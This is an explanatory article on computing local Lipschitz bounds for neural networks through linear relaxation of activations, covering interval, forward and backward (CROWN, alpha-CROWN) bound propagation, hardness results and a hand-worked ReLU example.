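# Local Lipschitz bounds from linear relaxation of activations in auto_LiRPA and Decomon

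## What is a local Lipschitz bound, and why is it hard to compute?

A neural network turns an input, such as the pixel values of an image, into an output, such as a score for each possible label, by alternating matrix multiplications with a simple nonlinear function. A local Lipschitz bound is a proven upper limit on how much the output can change, relative to the change in input, between any two inputs in a given region. The region might be all images that differ only slightly from one photograph at each pixel. Researchers use these bounds to study how well a network withstands small changes to its input, as well as its fairness and generalisation.

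A Lipschitz bound is an upper limit on the Lipschitz constant. One way to compute such a bound is linear relaxation. This method replaces each nonlinear step with a straight line below it and another above it, then carries those lines through the calculation of the network's derivative. The software library auto_LiRPA implements linear relaxation for networks written in PyTorch, and Decomon does so for networks written in Keras.

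### The Lipschitz constant of a network on a region

The Lipschitz constant of a function $f$ on a region $X$ is the largest ratio of output change to input change over all pairs of inputs in $X$. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks*, write it for an arbitrary pair of norms, $\alpha$ for the input and $\beta$ for the output:

$$L^{(\alpha,\beta)}(f,X)=\sup_{x,y\in X,\;x\neq y}\frac{\|f(x)-f(y)\|_\beta}{\|x-y\|_\alpha}$$

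The symbol "sup" stands for the largest value that the ratio reaches or approaches. A norm measures the size of a vector. The Euclidean norm, written $\ell_2$, is ordinary length, the $\ell_1$ norm adds up the absolute values of the entries, and the $\ell_\infty$ norm takes the largest of them. The same network has different Lipschitz constants under different norms, so a constant is hard to interpret without knowing which norms were used. The numbers below use $\ell_\infty$ for both input and output unless labeled otherwise. This choice fits box-shaped regions, in which each coordinate can change by up to a fixed radius.

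The constant is global if $X$ is the whole input space. *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2022) takes $X$ to be a small box around one input, which makes the constant local. A global constant has to cover pairs of inputs that lie far apart, so it can be much larger than the local constant around the input of interest.

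A network small enough to work out by hand makes this concrete. It has two inputs, two hidden layers of two neurons each, and one output:

$$W_1=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&-2\end{pmatrix},\; b_1=\begin{pmatrix}0\\0\end{pmatrix},\quad W_2=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\; b_2=\begin{pmatrix}-2\\0\end{pmatrix},\quad W_3=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\end{pmatrix},\; b_3=0$$

After each of the first two layers comes the ReLU (rectified linear unit), the function $\max(0,t)$, which passes positive values through and sets negative ones to zero. Call this network the running example, and let its region be the box of radius 1 around the point $(2,1)$, so that $x_1$ lies between 1 and 3 and $x_2$ between 0 and 2. Written out, the network computes

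$$p_1=x_1+x_2,\qquad p_2=x_1-2x_2,$$
$$q_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(p_1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(p_2)-2,\qquad q_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(p_1)+\mathrm{ReLU}(p_2),$$
$$f=2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(q_1)+\mathrm{ReLU}(q_2).$$

On the box, $p_1$ and $q_2$ are always at least 1, so their ReLUs leave them unchanged. The other two values, $p_2$ and $q_1$, take both signs. All four on/off combinations of their ReLUs occur somewhere in the box, and $f$ is linear on each of them.

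| $p_2$ | $q_1$ | $f$ on this piece | Gradient | Sum of absolute entries | A point on the piece |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| negative | negative | $x_1+x_2$ | $(1,1)$ | 2 | $(1.1,\,0.7)$ |
| positive | negative | $2x_1-x_2$ | $(2,-1)$ | 3 | $(2,\,0.3)$ |
| negative | positive | $3x_1+3x_2-4$ | $(3,3)$ | 6 | $(2,\,1.5)$ |
| positive | positive | $2x_1+5x_2-4$ | $(2,5)$ | 7 | $(2,\,0.8)$ |

### From pairs of points to derivatives

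The definition ranges over pairs of inputs, which are awkward to search. If the function is smooth and the region is convex (it contains the line segment between any two of its points), we can search over single points instead. The Jacobian of $f$ at $x$ is the matrix of partial derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs, and the Lipschitz constant equals the largest norm of this matrix over the region.

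Along the straight line from $x$ to $y$, the total change in $f$ is the integral of the local Jacobian times each small step. If no Jacobian along the line has norm above $K$, the total change is at most $K\|x-y\|$, so the Lipschitz constant cannot exceed the largest Jacobian norm. It also cannot be smaller, because a short enough step from the point where the Jacobian norm is largest, in the direction in which $f$ changes fastest, gives a ratio of output change to input change as close to that norm as one likes.

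On a convex region, the Lipschitz constant of a differentiable function equals the supremum of its derivative's norm. This can fail on a region that isn't convex. Suppose a function is 0 on the interval from 0 to 1, 1 on the interval from 2 to 3, and undefined in between. Its derivative is zero everywhere it is defined, yet for two points near opposite edges of the gap, the ratio of the change in output to the distance between them is close to 1. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, a survey by Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), gives convexity as the condition for equality. Jordan and Dimakis state their theorem for any open set, but their proof integrates along the segment between the two points, so it also requires a convex region. The equality holds for boxes and balls because they are convex.

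The norm of the Jacobian here is the induced norm, the greatest size of $Jv$ over all input steps $v$ of size at most 1. With $\ell_\infty$ on both sides it has a simple formula, the largest absolute row sum:

$$\|J\|_\infty=\max_k\sum_j |J_{kj}|$$

A step $v$ in the unit box has the largest product with row $k$ when each entry of $v$ is $+1$ or $-1$, matching the sign of the corresponding entry in the row, so that every term in the sum is nonnegative. A network with one output has a single row, its gradient, so the norm is the sum of the absolute values of the partial derivatives.

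The gradient of a ReLU network jumps at the boundaries between linear pieces, so the ordinary Jacobian does not exist there. The standard substitute is the Clarke Jacobian, which consists of all limits of Jacobians at nearby points where the derivative exists, along with every weighted average of those limits (their convex hull). For a single ReLU at zero, this is the interval from 0 to 1. Jordan and Dimakis proved that the Lipschitz constant equals the largest norm over all Clarke Jacobians in the region, for functions with one or several outputs. Averaging never raises the maximum, since the norm of an average is at most the largest norm among the Jacobians averaged. The Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network on an open convex region is therefore the largest gradient norm among the linear pieces that meet the region.

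The exact local Lipschitz constant for the running example is 7, as the second-to-last column of the table shows. The pair $(2,0.8)$ and $(2.05,0.85)$ attains it. The output rises from 4.00 to 4.35 while each input increases by 0.05, a ratio of 7.

The centre of the box, $(2,1)$, lies on a kink because $p_2=2-2\cdot1=0$ there. If the slope of that ReLU is some $s$ between 0 and 1, the chain rule gives the gradient $(3-s,\,3+2s)$, whose norm is $6+s$. PyTorch sets the slope of ReLU at zero to 0 and would return $(3,3)$, which belongs to the Clarke Jacobian but does not have the largest norm. In other cases, the returned value is not in the Clarke Jacobian at all. Jordan and Dimakis give the example $2x-\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, which equals $x$ and so has derivative 1 everywhere, but PyTorch returns 2 at zero. They also show that, for almost every choice of weights, the chain rule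 yields exactly the Clarke Jacobian if all slopes from 0 to 1 are allowed at the kinks. For the remaining weights, it can yield extra matrices, but an upper bound stays valid because these can raise the maximum but not lower it.

### Estimates from samples and bounds from layers

Computing gradients at random inputs and taking the largest norm gives only a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, however many inputs one samples. In the running example, the steepest piece fills 25/144 of the box, about 17 per cent. Ten random points all miss it roughly 15 per cent of the time, and the largest norm found is then 6 or less.

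On trained networks the shortfall can be much larger. Jordan and Dimakis compared several estimators with exact values on small networks trained to tell handwritten ones from sevens and on networks trained on synthetic data. Random sampling was 42 per cent too low on the handwriting networks and 33 per cent too low on the synthetic-data networks. CLEVER, a heuristic that uses extreme value statistics to extrapolate from sampled gradients, was 37 per cent too low on the handwriting networks and 28 per cent too high on the synthetic-data networks. Without the exact value, a user cannot tell which of these errors has occurred. A proven upper bound may be too high, sometimes by a lot, but it can support a guarantee.

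The cheapest proven upper bound multiplies the norms of the layers. It follows from a rule about composed functions that Luo and colleagues prove in two lines: if one function stretches distances by at most $K_1$ and the next by at most $K_2$, the two together stretch them by at most $K_1K_2$. ReLU has Lipschitz constant 1, so it contributes nothing to the product, and what remains is

$$L(f)\le\|W_1\|\cdot\|W_2\|\cdot\|W_3\|.$$

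In the running example, the largest absolute row sums are 3, 2 and 3, so the bound is 18, while the true value is 7.

Most of the error in the product comes from ignoring direction. Each factor is the most that one layer can stretch any step, and the product is exact only if the step that one layer stretches most leaves it in the direction that the next layer stretches most. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, analysed this for the Euclidean norm and found that the product can lose a multiplicative factor at every activation layer, because the worst directions of consecutive layers tend not to line up. In the example, the first layer stretches the step $(1,-1)$ by its full factor of 3, into $(0,3)$. The second layer turns that into $(-3,3)$, which is no larger, and the output layer turns it into $-3$. Even with every ReLU switched on, which reduces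 the network to the matrix product $W_3W_2W_1=(2,5)$, the norm is 7, so none of the excess in the figure of 18 comes from the ReLUs.

The other defect is that the formula does not include the region's centre or radius, or the biases, which determine where the kinks lie. If the region shrinks to the box of radius 0.25 around $(2,0.3)$, $p_2$ stays above 0.6 and $q_1$ below $-0.3$, so the network is $2x_1-x_2$ there and the exact local constant drops to 3. The layer product is still 18. This network's global constant is 7, the same as the local constant on the larger box, so restricting the region lowers the constant only for the smaller box, by more than a factor of two. To reflect this difference, a bound has to use information about which ReLUs can switch within the region.

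In Jordan and Dimakis's comparison, a version of the layer product exceeded the exact constant by 213 per cent on the handwriting networks and by 997 per cent on the synthetic ones. Their version included an extra factor to convert between norms, so the misalignment of layers does not explain all of the excess.

### What the hardness results rule out

We could find the exact constant in the running example by checking four cases, because only two ReLUs can switch. With $m$ such ReLUs there may be $2^m$ cases. Results from complexity theory mostly rule out a cleverer procedure that avoids enumerating them, with exceptions that depend on the norm, the depth and the number of inputs.

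Scaman and Virmaux proved that deciding whether the Lipschitz constant is at most a given number is NP-hard, even for networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs and no biases, measured in Euclidean norms over the whole input space. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can decide this in polynomial time for every such network. This result leaves open whether a polynomial-time algorithm could closely approximate the constant.

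Jordan and Dimakis showed that the local Lipschitz constant is hard even to approximate for networks with two hidden layers, at least for the $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ norms. If the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an answer within a factor that grows almost in proportion to the number of inputs. The hypothesis is that the logic problem 3-SAT has no sub-exponential algorithm, a somewhat stronger conjecture than P ≠ NP. Their proof turns a graph into a network. Each vertex becomes an input and also gets a neuron in the second hidden layer, which is active only if the vertex's own input is close to $+1$ and the inputs of all its neighbours are close to $-1$. Two neighbouring vertices therefore can't both have active neurons, and the weights are set so that each active neuron can add exactly 1 to the $\ell_1$ norm of the gradient. So the largest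 gradient norm equals the size of the largest set of vertices with no edge between them, which is known to be hard to approximate.

The proof takes the region to be the whole input space, but the problem is just as hard on the cube where every coordinate lies between $-1$ and $1$. The steepest gradient in the construction already occurs at a point in that cube, so restricting the region to the cube leaves the constant unchanged.

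Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, settled whether having few inputs makes exact computation easier for networks with one output. For a network with $\ell$ layers of width at most $n$ and $d$ inputs, listing all linear pieces takes about $n^{(\ell-1)d}$ steps, times a polynomial factor. For fixed depth and a fixed number of inputs, this is polynomial in the width, so exact computation is feasible for a controller with two or three inputs. But the number of steps grows exponentially with $d$. With one hidden layer of 100 neurons, there are on the order of $10^4$ pieces for two inputs and up to $10^{20}$ for ten.

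A problem is fixed-parameter tractable in the number of inputs if some algorithm solves it in a running time where that number affects only a separate factor, not the exponent on the network's size. A proof of W[1]-hardness is strong evidence that no such algorithm exists. Froese and colleagues proved that exact computation is W[1]-hard in the number of inputs for every $\ell_p$ norm, even with one hidden layer. With two or more hidden layers, the same holds for approximation within any constant factor. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, plain enumeration is essentially the best an exact method can do in the worst case.

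Input-convex networks are where the picture becomes uneven. Their weights after the first layer are non-negative, which makes the output a convex function of the input (the running example, with its $-1$ in $W_2$, does not qualify). For these, Froese and colleagues found that the $\ell_1$ constant takes polynomial time and that the $\ell_\infty$ constant is fixed-parameter tractable in the number of inputs. The simplest network of this kind shows why:

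$$f(x)=\sum_r \mathrm{ReLU}(a_r^\top x)$$

Its $\ell_\infty$ constant is the largest value of $f$ over the $2^d$ vectors with entries $\pm1$, and its $\ell_1$ constant is the largest value over the $2d$ vectors with one entry of $\pm1$ and zeros elsewhere.

The Euclidean norm has no such list, since any direction on the sphere might be the worst. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana (2026), in *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify*, proved that deciding the Euclidean constant of this same one-line network is NP-complete, and W[1]-hard in the number of inputs, even when the region is the unit ball. Other groups independently proved the W[1]-hardness in the same year, for every $\ell_p$ norm with $p$ strictly between 1 and infinity. A fine enough grid of directions on the sphere approximates the constant within a factor $1+\varepsilon$ in time that grows like $(1/\varepsilon)^{O(d)}$, which is practical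 for low $d$ and a fixed $\varepsilon$. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana also showed that, under standard assumptions, no deterministic scheme can reduce this time to a polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$ whose exponent does not depend on $d$.

All of these theorems concern worst-case networks, which encode graph problems. A network trained on real data may be far easier. Jordan and Dimakis used an integer-programming solver to compute exact constants for their handwriting networks, which have 784 inputs and 60 hidden neurons. This took about 70 seconds on average, with wide variation between runs, and they did not expect the method to scale to large image classifiers. Hardness also doesn't rule out a fast upper bound that is valid for every network, since the layer product is already one. But unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee in advance that its bound for a network with two or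 more hidden layers will be within a fixed factor of the true constant.

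## How do linear relaxations bound a network's output, and why is that not yet a Lipschitz bound?

Researchers developed linear relaxation to bound a network's output over a region of inputs. Finding the exact output range is intractable for large networks, so linear relaxation computes bounds that may be wider than the true range. These bounds are sound, meaning that the true output never falls outside them. The Lipschitz constant concerns the output's rate of change rather than its values, but computing a Lipschitz bound reuses most of the same steps.

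Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*, the paper that introduced auto_LiRPA, use the name linear relaxation based perturbation analysis (LiRPA) for methods that enclose the output between two linear functions of the input:

$$\underline a^\top x+\underline b\;\le\; f(x)\;\le\;\overline a^\top x+\overline b\qquad\text{for all }x\in X.$$

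A linear function is easy to maximise over a box, because each coordinate can go to whichever end of its interval helps. For a box with centre $x_0$ and radius $\varepsilon$,

$$\max_{x\in X}\left(\overline a^\top x+\overline b\right)=\overline a^\top x_0+\varepsilon\,\|\overline a\|_1+\overline b,$$

and the minimum of the lower function has a minus sign in front of $\varepsilon$. The remaining work is to find the two linear functions, and the activations are the only obstacle, since everything else in the network is linear already.

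### Two lines around a ReLU

Suppose a neuron's pre-activation value $t$ lies between $l$ and $u$. If $l\ge0$ or $u\le0$, the ReLU is linear on the whole interval and needs no approximation. Unstable neurons, those with $l<0<u$, are harder to handle.

For the upper line, join the points $(l,0)$ and $(u,u)$. The ReLU is convex, so its graph never rises above a straight line between two of its own points. Any other valid upper line has to be at least 0 at $l$ and at least $u$ at $u$, so it can't be lower than this one anywhere on the interval. For the lower line, any slope $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 through the origin works, because $\alpha t\le t$ when $t$ is positive and $\alpha t\le0$ when $t$ is negative. Together,

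$$\alpha t\;\le\;\mathrm{ReLU}(t)\;\le\;\frac{u}{u-l}\,(t-l),\qquad 0\le\alpha\le1.$$

In the running example, $p_2=x_1-2x_2$ lies between $-3$ and $3$, so the upper line for its ReLU is $0.5t+1.5$. The line touches the ReLU at both ends of this interval and is furthest from it at $t=0$, where the line's value is 1.5 and the ReLU's is 0.

There is no lower line that beats all the others. Slope 0 is exact for negative values and slope 1 is exact for positive ones. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, introduced the CROWN method and proposed choosing the slope that leaves the smallest area between the line and the ReLU. That area is

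$$\tfrac12(1-\alpha)\,u^2+\tfrac12\,\alpha\,l^2,$$

which changes linearly with $\alpha$, so the smallest area is at one end of the range. Their rule is therefore slope 1 if $u\ge|l|$ and slope 0 otherwise.

An earlier method, Fast-Lin, always gave the lower line the same slope as the upper one. On networks with 1,024 neurons per layer, Zhang and colleagues could certify input perturbations 19 to 26 per cent larger than Fast-Lin could, in roughly twice the computing time. Both methods used the same upper lines, so the gain came from the choice of lower slope.

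### Tangents and chords for S-shaped activations

The hyperbolic tangent, sigmoid and arctangent all have S-shaped graphs that are convex for negative inputs and concave for positive ones. Zhang and colleagues bound all three with the same construction.

If the whole interval is positive, the function is concave on it, so a tangent at any point of the interval lies above the function and the chord between the two endpoints lies below. On a negative interval, the chord is the upper line and a tangent is the lower one.

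An interval that contains zero needs a mixture. The upper line starts at the left endpoint of the graph and touches the curve at some point $d\ge0$, which satisfies

$$\frac{\sigma(d)-\sigma(l)}{d-l}=\sigma'(d).$$

This equation has no closed-form solution for these functions, so a program finds $d$ by binary search. If $d$ would fall beyond $u$, the upper line is the chord. Symmetrically, the lower line starts at the right endpoint and touches the curve at some $d\le0$.

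On the interval from $-3$ to 3, the upper line for the hyperbolic tangent touches the curve near $t=0.97$ and is about $0.44t+0.32$. By symmetry, the lower line is about $0.44t-0.32$. At $t=3$ the upper line reaches 1.64, although the hyperbolic tangent never exceeds 1. A linear bound can therefore be looser than a constant one over part of the interval, which is one reason to combine them.

### Why pre-activation bounds come first

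All these lines depend on $l$ and $u$ and are valid only between them. Suppose we had wrongly assumed that $p_2$ stays between $-1$ and $1$. The upper line would then be $0.5t+0.5$, which equals 2 at $t=3$, but the ReLU equals 3 there. One wrong interval like this could make the final output bounds false.

A program therefore has to bound the neurons of one layer before it can relax their activations and move on to the next. The first layer is easy to bound because its pre-activation values are linear functions of the input. In the running example, $p_1=x_1+x_2$ lies in $[1,5]$ and $p_2$ lies in $[-3,3]$, and both intervals are exact. From the second layer on, the values depend on earlier activations, and the methods differ in how much of that dependence they preserve.

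Interval bound propagation (IBP) remembers none of it. Each neuron passes on only a smallest and a largest value, and the next layer combines them as if they could vary independently. A positive weight takes the upper end of an incoming interval to get the largest result, while a negative weight takes the lower end. In the example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(p_1)$ lies in $[1,5]$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(p_2)$ in $[0,3]$, so

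$$q_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(p_1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(p_2)-2\in[1-3-2,\;5-0-2]=[-4,3],$$

and $q_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(p_1)+\mathrm{ReLU}(p_2)$ lies in $[1,8]$. The output $2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(q_1)+\mathrm{ReLU}(q_2)$ then lies in $[1,14]$.

The true range of $q_1$ is $[-2,3]$. The value $-4$ would need $p_1=1$ and $p_2=3$ at once, but $p_1$ equals 1 only at the corner $(1,0)$ of the box and $p_2$ equals 3 only at the corner $(3,0)$. IBP doesn't track which inputs produced which value, so it can't rule out the combination. Such errors tend to accumulate with depth, and Xu, Shi and colleagues note that IBP bounds can be very loose.

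### Forward and hybrid propagation

Forward propagation keeps the dependence on the input. For every neuron it stores two linear functions of $x$, one below and one above, and it builds those of the next layer from them. Substituting $p_2=x_1-2x_2$ into the two lines, with lower slope 0, gives

$$0\le\mathrm{ReLU}(p_2)\le 0.5x_1-x_2+1.5.$$

The weight of $\mathrm{ReLU}(p_2)$ in $q_1$ is $-1$, and multiplying an inequality by a negative number reverses it. The lower bound of $q_1$ therefore uses the upper bound of $\mathrm{ReLU}(p_2)$, and vice versa:

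$$0.5x_1+2x_2-3.5\;\le\;q_1\;\le\;x_1+x_2-2.$$

Over the box, this gives $q_1\in[-3,3]$, which is tighter than the interval result. In the same way, $q_2$ lies between $x_1+x_2$ and $1.5x_1+1.5$, so it stays in $[1,6]$ and its ReLU never switches off. The upper line for $\mathrm{ReLU}(q_1)$ is $0.5q_1+1.5$, so we get

$$f\le2\,(0.5q_1+1.5)+q_2\le(x_1+x_2-2)+3+(1.5x_1+1.5)=2.5x_1+x_2+2.5\le12.$$

The lower bound is $x_1+x_2\ge1$. Forward propagation therefore puts the output in $[1,12]$, compared with $[1,14]$ for intervals.

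Constant bounds are sometimes tighter than linear ones. With lower slope 1, for instance, the linear lower bound of $\mathrm{ReLU}(p_2)$ falls to $-3$ on the box, while interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of at least 0. A hybrid forward scheme propagates both constant and linear bounds and can use the tighter of the two at each neuron. Ducoffe's (2025) slides on the Keras library, *Introducing DECOMON*, list this scheme alongside IBP and purely linear forward propagation.

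### Backward propagation: CROWN

CROWN works in the other direction. It starts with the output and replaces each layer by the layer before it, until only the input remains. DeepPoly, developed separately, is an equivalent formulation. At each activation layer the current expression is a weighted sum $\sum_j c_j\,\sigma(h_j)$, where $h_j$ is the pre-activation value of neuron $j$. Write $\overline s_jh_j+\overline t_j$ for the upper line of that neuron and $\underline s_jh_j+\underline t_j$ for its lower line. The substitution rule for an upper bound is

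$$\sum_j c_j\,\sigma(h_j)\;\le\;\sum_{c_j\ge0}c_j\,(\overline s_jh_j+\overline t_j)+\sum_{c_j<0}c_j\,(\underline s_jh_j+\underline t_j).$$

An upper bound uses the upper line where the coefficient is positive and the lower line where it is negative. A lower bound reverses this choice. After the substitution, the expression is linear in $h$, which is itself a linear function of the previous layer's activations, so multiplying by the weight matrix moves the expression one layer back.

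For the upper bound in the running example, start with $f=2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(q_1)+\mathrm{ReLU}(q_2)$. The coefficient 2 is positive, so $\mathrm{ReLU}(q_1)$ becomes $0.5q_1+1.5$. The ReLU of $q_2$ is always on and becomes $q_2$. This gives

$$f\le q_1+q_2+3.$$

Now write out $q_1$ and $q_2$. The terms $-\mathrm{ReLU}(p_2)$ and $+\mathrm{ReLU}(p_2)$ cancel, and what remains is

$$f\le2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(p_1)+1=2x_1+2x_2+1\le11.$$

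This is the true maximum, which the network reaches at the corner $(3,2)$. Forward propagation gave 12 because it bounded $q_1$ and $q_2$ separately. Its upper bound on $q_1$ used 0 for $\mathrm{ReLU}(p_2)$, while its upper bound on $q_2$ used the upper line for the same ReLU. Backward propagation adds up the neuron's coefficients before replacing it with a linear bound, so it avoids this contradiction.

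Xu, Shi and colleagues extended this to networks where several later computations use the same value, such as those with skip connections. Their algorithm adds up all the coefficients that reach a node before moving past it. They proved that the resulting bounds are sound on any computational graph without cycles.

With lower slope 0 on both unstable neurons, the lower bound is

$$f\ge0+q_2\ge\mathrm{ReLU}(p_1)+0=x_1+x_2\ge1.$$

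CROWN therefore places the output in $[1,11]$, while the true range is $[1.5,11]$.

The calculation above used the interval $[-3,3]$ for $q_1$, which the backward pass does not produce. Ducoffe calls any procedure that supplies such pre-activation bounds an oracle. Full CROWN uses CROWN itself as the oracle, treating each hidden neuron as the output of a smaller network and propagating backward from it to the input. Zhang and colleagues give a running time that grows as $m^2n^3$ for a network of $m$ layers with $n$ neurons each. The $m^2$ factor arises because each layer needs its own pass through all the layers before it.

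An oracle can save computation by running IBP once and then making a single backward pass from the output. The auto_LiRPA documentation calls this CROWN-IBP and also lists a forward pass followed by a backward one. It calls such combinations "hybrid", but they differ from Decomon's hybrid forward scheme. In the example, IBP gives the wider interval $[-4,3]$ for $q_1$, which raises its upper line to $\tfrac37(q_1+4)$. The two copies of $\mathrm{ReLU}(p_2)$ no longer cancel exactly, and the upper output bound becomes $156/14$, about 11.14.

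| Scheme | $q_1$ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals (IBP) | $[-4,3]$ | $[1,14]$ |
| Forward, lower slopes 0 | $[-3,3]$ | $[1,12]$ |
| CROWN-IBP, lower slopes 0 | $[-4,3]$ | $[1,11.14]$ |
| CROWN, lower slopes 0 | $[-3,3]$ | $[1,11]$ |
| CROWN, optimised lower slopes | $[-3,3]$ | $[1.5,11]$ |
| True range | $[-2,3]$ | $[1.5,11]$ |

### Optimising the lower slopes

Slope 0 suited this network, but the smallest-area rule would have given a worse lower bound than plain intervals. Slopes 0 and 1 give equal areas for $p_2$, because its pre-activation bounds are $-3$ and 3, and the rule as Zhang and colleagues state it uses slope 1 in a tie. The upper bound of $q_1$ then rises from 3 to 4, so the slope for $q_1$ is also 1, and the output bounds become $[-3,12]$. A line that fits one neuron closely can still give loose output bounds, because the neuron's effect on the output depends on the later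 weights.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, treat the slopes as free parameters and search for good values. The resulting method is known as α-CROWN. Every $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 gives a sound bound, so a program can adjust all the slopes by gradient ascent and stop whenever it likes. For the lower bound it solves

$$\max_{\alpha\in[0,1]^m}\;\min_{x\in X}\;\underline f(x,\alpha),$$

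where $m$ is the number of unstable neurons and $\underline f(x,\alpha)$ is the linear lower function that CROWN produces with those slopes. The inner minimum has the closed form given earlier for a box. Only the outer maximisation needs a search, and a search that ends early costs tightness but not soundness.

In the running example, keep slope 0 for $q_1$ and let the lower slope of $p_2$ be $\alpha$. The lower function of the output is then

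$$(x_1+x_2)+\alpha\,(x_1-2x_2)=(1+\alpha)\,x_1+(1-2\alpha)\,x_2.$$

Its minimum on the box is $1+\alpha$ for $\alpha$ up to one half and $3-3\alpha$ for larger $\alpha$. The best slope is therefore 0.5, which gives the true minimum of 1.5. The smallest-area rule can't yield this slope because it only yields 0 or 1.

The best slope can differ from one bound to another. The upper bound of $q_1$ is $3+\alpha$, which is tightest at slope 0. A program can use one set of slopes for that bound and another for the output, since each bound is sound by itself.

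A linear program, which optimises a linear objective under linear constraints, can keep both extreme lower lines of a ReLU, $0$ and $t$, along with the upper line. Together these form a triangle, whereas CROWN uses only one lower line. Xu, Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier result that the best slopes recover the linear program's bound exactly if both methods start with the same pre-activation bounds. Slope optimisation can do better than this because it can also improve the hidden layers' pre-activation bounds, which the usual linear program takes as fixed.

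The lower bound of $q_1$ in the table stays at $-3$ even after optimisation because it depends on the upper line of $\mathrm{ReLU}(p_2)$, which has no free slope. At the corner $(1,0)$, $p_2$ equals 1 and the ReLU returns 1, but the upper line allows 2. A linear program with the triangle relaxation also gives $-3$. Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, describe this limit on methods that relax one neuron at a time as the convex relaxation barrier.

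One way to get past it is to use linear constraints that involve several neurons at once. Doing this for every neuron takes a lot of computation, so Shmuel and Katz select a few neurons with the heuristics that other verifiers use to choose where to split a problem. With this addition, the verifier Marabou solved 49 per cent more of their test queries than its basic version did, and its running time fell by 17 per cent. Their queries concerned small fully connected networks for handwritten digits, so the result is weak evidence of how the method would perform on large image models.

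The other way is to split the problem into two cases, $p_2\ge0$ and $p_2\le0$, because the ReLU is linear in each. The lower bound of $q_1$ is $-2$ in the positive case and $-1$ in the negative one, so the true minimum is $-2$. This method is called branch and bound. Its drawback is that the number of cases can double with every neuron we split.

### Activations without hand-made lines

Optimising a slope is simple for a ReLU because we know in advance which slopes are sound. Many recent networks use other activations, such as GELU, which multiplies the input by the Gaussian cumulative distribution function, or Mish, defined as $t\tanh(\ln(1+e^t))$. For these, someone has to either derive a family of sound lines by hand or break the function into simpler pieces and relax each one, which gives looser bounds.

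Kern, Antal and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions*, found a way around the hand derivation. Their method, SLiR, takes any slope $m$ and shifts the line up just far enough to make it sound:

$$b(m)=\max_{t\in[l,u]}\left(\sigma(t)-mt\right).$$

The line $mt+b(m)$ is then an upper bound by construction, and taking the minimum instead of the maximum gives a lower bound. A program can change the slope at every optimisation step and recompute the shift, so the bounds remain sound for every slope it tries.

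For a ReLU on $[-3,3]$, the maximum is at one of the endpoints, so $b(m)$ is the larger of $3m$ and $3-3m$. This is smallest at $m=0.5$, where the shift is 1.5, which gives the chord. For the hyperbolic tangent on the same interval, a slope of 0.3 needs a shift of about 0.47. That line is lower than the earlier tangent line at $t=3$ and higher at $t=-3$. Which line gives the better output bound depends on the rest of the network, so the slope is chosen by optimisation.

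The maximum can only lie at an endpoint or where $\sigma'(t)=m$. For the hyperbolic tangent, the second condition gives $t=\operatorname{artanh}(\pm\sqrt{1-m})$, so a program checks at most four points. If no such formula exists, SLiR first encloses the activation between two piecewise linear functions and computes the shift from those. Building this enclosure requires a Lipschitz constant for the activation, which is far easier to bound than a whole network's because the activation has only one input.

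Some slopes are not worth trying, because an upper bounding line can be so steep that it lies above a better one everywhere except at one endpoint. Kern and colleagues proved that restricting the slopes to those of the activation's convex hull on the interval excludes no useful lines. In their experiments, this restriction also made the optimisation much more stable.

They added SLiR to auto_LiRPA and compared it with α-CROWN on robustness tests for 100 handwritten digits per activation. With Mish, SLiR certified 66 digits and α-CROWN certified 6. With GELU, for which α-CROWN has its own hand-designed bounding lines, SLiR certified 75 and α-CROWN 70. The two methods certified almost the same number with the sigmoid and the hyperbolic tangent, for which good bounding lines have existed since CROWN. So the gain is mostly in activations that α-CROWN has to break into pieces. SLiR took 1.4 to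 1.9 times as long as α-CROWN on most of the convolutional digit networks, but it was faster on the one with Mish.

### Why output bounds do not bound the Lipschitz constant

At the centre of the box, $(2,1)$, the running example returns 5. CROWN bounds the output between 1 and 11 over the box, so moving each input by at most 1 from the centre changes the output by at most 6. The Lipschitz constant is 7, so 6 is not a Lipschitz bound.

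Dividing the change in output by the radius doesn't give a Lipschitz bound, because a smaller change over a shorter distance can have a larger ratio. Here, a change of 6 over the radius of 1 gives a ratio of 6. Lowering both inputs by $1/3$ from the centre, to $(5/3,2/3)$, reduces the output from 5 to $8/3$. That is a change of $7/3$ over a distance of $1/3$, a ratio of 7. Beyond that point $q_1$ switches off and the output falls more slowly, reaching 2 at the corner $(1,0)$, only 3 below its value at the centre. The bounds on the whole box don't show how steeply the output falls near the centre.

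The looser interval bound of 14 would give $14-5=9$, which exceeds 7 only by accident. The slope of $0.01\sin(10^6x)$, for example, reaches 10,000, but its values stay between $-0.01$ and $0.01$, so even perfect output bounds on a region of radius 1 would make the function look very flat.

Any two outputs in $[1,11]$ differ by at most 10, even when neither input is the centre. But the two inputs can be arbitrarily close, so this gives no finite bound on the ratio of output difference to input distance. Shrinking the box doesn't solve the problem unless we repeat the calculation for every radius and every centre.

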